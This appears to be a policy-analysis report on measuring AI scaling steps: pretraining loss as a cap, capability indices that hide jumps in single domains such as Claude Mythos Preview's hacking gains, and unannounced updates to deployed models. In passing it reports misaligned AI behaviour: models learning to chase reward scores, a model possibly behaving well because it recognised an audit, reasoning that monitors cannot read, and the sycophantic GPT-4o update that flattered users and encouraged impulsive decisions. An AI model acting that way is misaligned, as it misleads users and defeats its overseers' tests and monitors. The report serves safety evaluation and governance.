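In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. In a milder case, a model might give one token in every 500 a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, which adds about 0.028 to the average. That is almost the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model, but the person using the finished model might never notice the difference.

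An auditor with access to the developer's smaller training runs could check whether the reported loss lies on the scaling curve fitted to those runs. This would expose a trick that the developer used only on the final model, but not one used in every run.

### Would a cap push developers towards riskier training?

If an agreement limited pretraining alone, Kaplan expects companies to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply RL much more intensively. They might also move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. He considers this shift toward RL more dangerous than stronger pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of what its developers wanted. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

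As evidence, he cites misbehaviour scores from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Models that were stronger after pretraining scored lower. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67.

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for test awareness, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of the pretrained model but does not examine the intensity of RL. To test Kaplan's prediction, Anthropic would have to give the same small model different amounts of RL and compare the results.

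OpenAI has the opposite worry. It has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors can't see the reasoning behind those tasks. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledges both findings and adds one from Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that monitoring models can improve along with pretraining, and that on balance capping pretraining while leaving RL unlimited is riskier.

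The disagreement matters for step size because each company worries about a different axis. More pretraining may make a model's reasoning harder to see, while more RL may teach it worse goals. Either could make old safety tests unreliable, but loss measures only the growth in pretraining.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 look fairly close on AECI, with scores of 176.4 and 179.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Their losses are 0.761 and 0.237. The two companies measure loss on different data, and code full of standard phrases is much easier to predict than a novel, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text far better.

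Even on identical text, loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a line of code the same total probability, e^−20. One tokenizer splits the line into 25 tokens, so its model's loss is 20/25, or 0.80. The other splits it into 20 tokens, so its model's loss is 1.00. The models predict the line equally well, but their losses differ by more than those of GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

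OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the company's published figures do not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally needs fewer tokens for the same text. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse beside GPT-4 than it should, and pretraining would seem to have stalled more than it did.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but somebody still has to choose the text. Paloma, a benchmark by Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023), measures how well models predict text from 546 English and code domains, because a model that improves on one kind of text may not improve equally on another. A common limit would need a similar range of text, which would have to stay secret or be new, because models predict text from their training data unusually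 well.

Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most at first. This is right for measuring a scaling step, since a developer only has to test its old and new models on the same text and correct for any change of tokenizer. A limit shared between companies is harder to set, because Google can't interpret a figure of 0.70 on OpenAI's code until both companies run the same test.

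### How much progress a cap would leave

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve at constant loss, but not how quickly this happens across the field. Ivanov estimated the rate from open-weight models, whose pretrained versions anyone can download and measure. He used all the reasoning models that had an ECI score and an available pretrained version, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This left 19 models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights.

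He measured their loss on nine datasets that were newer than any model's training data and adjusted the results for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

*c* is the yearly gain between models with the same loss, whatever caused the gain. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly depends on which kind of text he used. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

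If the same rate held under a cap, models could still gain about 14 ECI points in two years, more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A cap would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov notes that this slowdown might still be worth having, and might even be the right amount.

The result may not transfer to the leading companies. During the period Ivanov studied, developers were free to improve pretraining, so they had less reason to look for gains elsewhere. Under a cap they would move money and researchers into RL and inference, and progress at fixed loss could speed up, so Ivanov describes halving as the most that a cap could achieve. Progress could also be slower, because part of the 6.9 points may come from the early period when RL compute was cheap to multiply, and some open models may have learned from the outputs of stronger closed ones, which a company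 at the frontier cannot do.

The statistics are also open to doubt because newer open models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training, and the two are hard to separate with only 19 models. The calculation treats each model as independent evidence, although several come from the same developers and share methods.

### Loss, compute and a set of measures

Despite its faults, loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it also reflects gains from better pretraining methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss much better than compute for this reason, since efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

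Kaplan writes that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that figure. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but companies use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, which the FLOP count of a single run does not show.

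Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- capability after all training, using an index such as the ECI
- targeted internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

This set covers the gains from RL that loss doesn't capture, and the monitoring tests come closest to measuring what a small step has to guarantee. Kaplan also wants evaluators with employee-like access to test models before release. This matters because the largest steps may happen out of public view. Anthropic's internal November model is 6.9 AECI points ahead of its best released model, and Kaplan confirms that the company is already using it.

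Using more measures leaves open what to do when they disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a company wait some days after finishing a new internal frontier model before using it for capability research. This precaution does not depend on how the disagreement is resolved. It would give evaluators time to measure the step before the new model helps build the next one, though it would not make the step smaller.

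## How an average can hide a large jump in one domain

Suppose a developer tests its old and new models in ten domains. Nine scores rise by 1 point and the tenth rises by 20. The average gain is (9 × 1 + 20) / 10, or 2.9 points, the same as if every domain had gained 2.9. That average may be enough if the tenth domain is poetry, but it is the wrong measure for safety if the domain is cyberattack or AI research, because tests designed around the old model's abilities in that domain may no longer be adequate.

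Adding harmless domains makes the problem worse. With forty more that each gain 1 point, the average gain falls to 1.4, even though the model is the same. Suppose a rule required new tests after an average gain of 5 points. With the original ten domains, the dangerous one could gain 40 points without triggering the tests if the other nine gained only 1 point each. An index fitted by item-response theory has the same weakness, because one unusual score among dozens barely changes the estimated ability.

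Developers can cause a large gain in one domain by building training environments for that kind of work. How common such lopsided gains are depends on how closely abilities usually improve together.

### One main factor and several smaller ones

Researchers study this with factor analysis and related methods. They start from a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for one hidden number per model that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second number that accounts for what is left, and so on.

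*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the main component explained about 80% and the top three together about 97%. The second and third components mostly reflected reasoning and programming. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the models better than one.

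These studies found a main factor that explains 80% of the variance in scores, but they compared weak models with strong ones. A scaling step usually connects two models of similar ability, so the 80% figure is a weaker reason to trust an average for measuring one. Suppose scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the main factor explains 80% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. If a new model's greater general ability would add only 3 points on that test, its actual gain could easily be −5 or +12.

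The smaller factors can also distinguish one company's models from another's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a second component on which Anthropic's models stood out because they were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Such a study cannot find a separate factor for an ability that none of its benchmarks test.

### Time horizons in different domains

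METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares domains in a common unit, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR mostly used public scores on nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments, and it estimated how long each task takes people. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, then searched for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original method's, and usually within 25%.

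| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Growth | One year's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubles every 2 to 6 months | 4x to 64x |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | about as fast | about as large |
| Tesla's self-driving | measured differently, from time between failures | 0.6 doublings a year | 1.5x |

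Computer use was about two years behind the first group. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People took a median of about 112 seconds per task and completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

A domain that lags because of one fault can catch up suddenly. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model succeeded on 20% of tasks and inaccurate clicks caused three-quarters of its failures, fixing them could raise its score to 80% with no gain in any other domain.

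These comparisons are noisy. Many of the human times are estimates, and OSWorld was the only benchmark of its type with usable data. In some domains a time horizon makes little sense. The length of a video barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon.

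Work that depends on judgement also lags. In METR's 2026 update, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, which makes it a natural test of whether a general index misses a dangerous jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph of Anthropic's internal capability index that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, about 161. At the earlier pace of about 15.6 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of trend.

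Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The average did not hide Mythos Preview's jump. The interval for hacking includes four months, and the general index also showed an unusually large step. However, Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, which its developers may have optimised for. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though the essay suspects errors in that conversion. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the general trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but did cross a threshold in cybersecurity.

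The cyber domain contains a clearer example of a hidden jump. A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is an input that uses the flaw to take control or cause damage. Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks measure exploit writing, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is strong. On the company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.8. It also completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking exercises but a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

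Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws is harder to judge. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to find flaws, and organisations that spend much more on searching might find far more flaws with an older model too. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in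 raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

The choice of tests almost hid the jump in exploits as well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare them. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The gap became obvious only when testers ran the April version on newer, harder benchmarks. A developer could therefore miss the largest gain even if it reported every domain separately.

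### Benchmark horizons and the companies' own work

AI research is another domain where a jump would matter, because it could speed up every later step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how its agents performed on real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The last two rows below are rough estimates from fitting METR's success curve to those figures:

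| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% | 2x |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7x |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they require extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks. Still, the same data can imply a large or small step, depending on the chosen success rate.

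Naam's 133-fold gap between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's internal one is also measured at 80% success. For Google the gap is 177-fold, which puts its internal horizon at about 9 minutes. Both figures come from comparing the best model from any company with each company's own data. With the same model on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

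Part of the gap arises because METR uses completion times from newcomers, who take longer than experienced staff. Errors in timing people seem too small to explain the rest. ErnestScribbler estimated a factor of 2.3 for a large systematic error, far below Naam's smallest ratio of 33.

Naam's post also answers three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and that some tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, that alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, even though the agent's ability is the same.

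Changes in what researchers delegate can also distort the trend, as The Rundown AI notes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the average would be 52%. If they shifted to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

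Ajeya Cotra drew a very different conclusion from Anthropic's data two weeks before Naam's post. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its own model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of it. Naam and Cotra are partly measuring different things, since agents could speed up research a good deal while still failing many of the tasks people give them.

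### Sudden jumps on single tasks

Jumps can look most dramatic on a single task, which is the narrowest domain. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on some simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

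Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the tester gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently, the score is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
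|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second starts near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues examined emergent abilities in one large collection of tests and found that over 92% appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When they scored arithmetic with metrics that give partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

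The compounding formula applies here too. Partial credit makes a jump easier to forecast, but an attacker gets nothing from an exploit that is 80% correct, so all-or-nothing scoring better reflects the harm for many dangerous tasks.

A smoother metric does not always remove the jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with metrics that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) described a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probability the model gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options are harder to forecast.

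Later researchers had some success at predicting jumps. Hu and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), let small models try each task until they succeeded. This can reveal a rise from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000, when an ordinary test would show zero both times. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), fine-tuned small models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the size of this shift helps to predict when it will appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could tell whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That covers one 4x step in Anthropic's old policy, but only for tasks somebody has already thought to test.

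### What to report instead of the average

A developer could report the largest gain in any domain, set a separate limit for each dangerous domain, or publish the whole profile of scores. In the opening example, reporting the largest gain would give 20 points instead of 2.9. However, noise inflates the largest gain. Suppose random error in each domain's measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. If capability hasn't changed, the average gain across ten domains will usually be within a point of zero, but the largest of the ten gains will be about 3 points on average.

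Here is how several rules would perform with that amount of error, assuming that errors in different domains are independent:

| New tests are required if | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a true 5-point gain in one domain |
|---|---|---|
| the average of ten domains rises by 1.3 points | 2% | 11% |
| any of ten domains rises by 4 points | 21% | 69% |
| any of ten domains rises by 5.7 points | 2% | 37% |
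| any of three named domains rises by 4 points | 7% | 69%, if it is a named domain |

Naming a few dangerous domains reduces false alarms without making the rule less sensitive within them. Google assesses Gemini 4 Argon separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. But somebody has to choose the domains in advance, and the rule would miss a jump elsewhere. Each domain also needs tests hard enough to leave room for improvement, and an index built from fewer benchmarks is less precise. Even with about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI could only narrow Mythos Preview's lead over the trend to between 3 and 13 months. The central estimate would have exceeded a six-month limit, although the true figure could have been as low as three months.

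Reporting the score for every domain loses the least information and lets outsiders choose their own weights, much as Epoch AI built its cyber index from other people's published results. However, it requires more testing and does not determine when anybody has to act. A company could draw attention to the nine domains that barely moved, while a critic could always find one that rose by chance. Publishing detailed scores for dangerous abilities may also show attackers which model to use.

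Developers can reduce false alarms by repeating a test before acting on the result. If a domain's score must rise by 4 points in two independent runs, the false-alarm rate across ten domains falls from 21% to about 0.5%, while the chance of detecting a true 5-point gain falls from 69% to 48%. A 20-point gain would meet the threshold in both runs almost every time. Repetition does not correct an error that affects both runs, such as a flawed grader or test questions that leaked into the training data.

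## Unannounced updates to deployed models

Repeating a test only helps if the system stays the same between runs. Most people use AI through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and the company can change the system behind it without telling anyone. Some of these changes happen on a clear date, while others overlap, reach different users on different days, or are too small to measure individually.

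### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a company can change the system around the model as well as the model's weights.

| What changes | Example | Can it raise capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | more training on user feedback | yes |
| Precision of the weights | storing each weight with fewer digits to save money | rarely |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the product gives the model) | a request for shorter answers | somewhat |
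| Routing | sending more requests to a larger model | yes |
| Default reasoning effort | a change from medium to high | yes, at a higher cost |
| Tools and memory | keeping the model's earlier reasoning | yes |
| Serving software | a new method of picking the next token | mostly by removing faults |

Changes to the weights can matter a lot even when pretraining loss stays the same, as it did for three Sonnet models. GPT-5.6 Sol's gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed that memory can matter just as much.

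DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases. Developers who want stability can often request a dated version, called a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine AI companies they studied offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each general name points to. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot runs.

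None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that they are using the model described in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching them to dated snapshots. Better identification is possible, as the hosting company Replicate shows by labeling each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

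In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of two OpenAI models. They asked the models whether numbers were prime and how many "happy" numbers a short range contained. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
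|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4 had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to about 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, its accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. GPT-4 did improve on questions that required combining several facts.

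Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in capability, because fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability that the model keeps. It also criticised the study for counting code as a failure if GPT-4 added explanatory text around it, and for originally testing primality only on prime numbers. The essay's own test on 500 composite numbers showed that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

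The 84% in the table comes from a later version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites. Guessing "prime" every time would score 50% on that test, so the March version could tell some primes and composites apart. The study's and the essay's findings probably differ because the study's composites included easy ones, such as even numbers, while the essay's had no factor below 30.

The distinction between behaviour and capability matters for safety because a model with a lower score may still have the ability, which a later update or a different prompt could bring out.

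Some updates were visible as distinct changes in test scores. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months, found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, with a stable period between them. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07 to 48.20 between March and April. Its score on an emotion-recognition test rose from 24.90 in June to 28.88 in July, then fell back to 25.10 by September.

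### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

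The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to achieve.

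The update would probably have registered as little or no step on a capability index. But it was large in the sense that matters for safety, because the old tests no longer predicted how the model would treat people. OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

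Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. This fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software discard the most probable next token.

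Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

In spring 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, because some users had faced very long waits.
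- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Weeks of testing had found no problem with the word limits, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like general inconsistency. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A user who noticed a decline in early April could have been seeing the effects of the first change, the second or both.

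The same settings can also raise capability. When Anthropic published its account in late April, the default effort for its newest model, Opus 4.7, was "xhigh", above the "high" setting that Opus 4.6 started with. If a company tested a model at high effort and later raised the default, the product would become more capable than the system it tested, with no new training.

### How outsiders detect a change

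Outsiders can detect many changes by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the comparison needs a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each from two systems. They compared the differences between the systems' answers with the differences within each system's answers, then calculated how often chance alone would produce so large a gap.

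The test caught altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

A cheaper test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and requested one token in reply. In controlled trials, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would give a randomly chosen altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time.

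They used the method to monitor 189 services for up to several months each and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. No company confirmed a change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace return log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its text output alone. The method uses prompts to which the model gives two different first words about equally often, even on its least random setting. A tiny change to the weights can make the model always give the same one.

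The false-alarm rate depends on the number of samples. If the two words are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same word a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. With ten samples, the rate falls to 0.2%. The researchers took three samples a day but used up to five prompts, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found 8 changes among 53 services. Public records from the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many weights.

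These tests detect differences much better than they detect improvement. A prompt like the letter "x" has no correct reply, and new chips or serving software can change the reply as easily as new training can. Two systems can also give very different answers to a task that both fail. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two systems' answers explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their programming scores.

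The tests also miss changes made in places they do not monitor. None of the three Claude Code problems affected Anthropic's programming interface (API), so someone monitoring only the API would have missed them. An outsider has to give a system tasks with known answers to find out whether it has improved, but six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

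### Many small updates instead of one release

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. A company could shorten that cycle to a week or a day by repeatedly training the model on users' ratings of the current version and releasing the result. If users slightly prefer agreeable answers, every update could make the model a little more agreeable, and comparing each version only with the one before it might never reveal a problem.

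Capability can accumulate in the same way. dprkay estimated that two versions of what appears to be the same pretrained Anthropic model were about three weeks of progress apart. Twelve updates of that size would add almost 20 points on Epoch AI's scale, as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron updates it every week, and each update raises its success rate on a set of difficult tasks by 2% of the previous value. If the rate starts at 50%, it is 51% after the first update. After twenty updates it has grown by a factor of

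1.02^20 ≈ 1.49

The success rate has risen from 50% to about 74%, a relative gain of 49%. The developer could easily miss each update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it would need to test each version on about 39,000 independent tasks. To detect the full rise to 74%, it would need only about 60 tasks per version.

A rule's effect therefore depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison:

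| A new review is required | Reviews during 20 updates | Largest gain before a review |
|---|---|---|
| after a 5% gain over the previous version | 0 | 49%, still without a review |
| after a 5% gain over the last reviewed version | 6 | 6% |
| after a 20% gain over the last reviewed version | 2 | 22% |
| every four weeks | 5 | 8% |

These figures assume perfect measurement. A developer with a small test set would struggle to enforce a 5% limit even against the right baseline, so the 20% limit or the fixed schedule might be more practical.

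Besides capability, developers can track the share of requests for which a new version makes a different choice, such as refusing instead of answering, as *RADE* (2026) recommends. If each of Heron's twenty updates changed the choice on 2% of requests, the last version could differ from the first on up to 40% of them, or on none if later updates reversed earlier ones. The developer can only find out by rerunning the original requests. This measure also misses changes in the content of an answer when both versions answer.

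### Which updates require a new review

European law defines when an update turns a high-risk AI system into a new one. The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, and providers must complete a conformity assessment to show that systems for those uses meet legal requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" creates a legally new system, which needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, for example from supporting a human decision to making the decision automatically. It is also substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment.

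Providers can avoid a new assessment by describing future retraining in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not addressed whether gradual drift counts as planned when the provider knows the limits of the drift but not its exact course.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how a manufacturer can get approval for a plan that specifies future changes, the tests for them and the acceptable results. Updates that follow the plan need no new application. This suits products that are retrained often, but a plan with only minimum scores would allow unlimited gains. To limit a model's dangerous abilities, the plan would also need maximum scores for them.

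It is similarly unclear whether a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model must add up the compute used for several changes when applying the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to "the modification or fine-tuning" in the singular, which does not settle the question. Twenty modifications that each used 2% of the original compute would all be far below the threshold, but together they would use 40%. The threshold is also of little use for judging changes to system prompts, routing or reasoning effort, which may need no training.

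| Rule | When an update needs a new review | Do small changes add up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | it changes the purpose, or is unplanned and affects compliance | unsettled for gradual learning |
| FDA change plan | it falls outside the approved plan | depends on the plan's baseline |
| EU, another company's general-purpose model | it uses over a third of the original compute | unclear from the FAQ |
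| OpenAI, 2025 policy | old safety reports no longer reasonably apply, or the update is unexpectedly capable | in principle |
| Google, 2026 policy | it could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk | in principle |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | the model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | yes |

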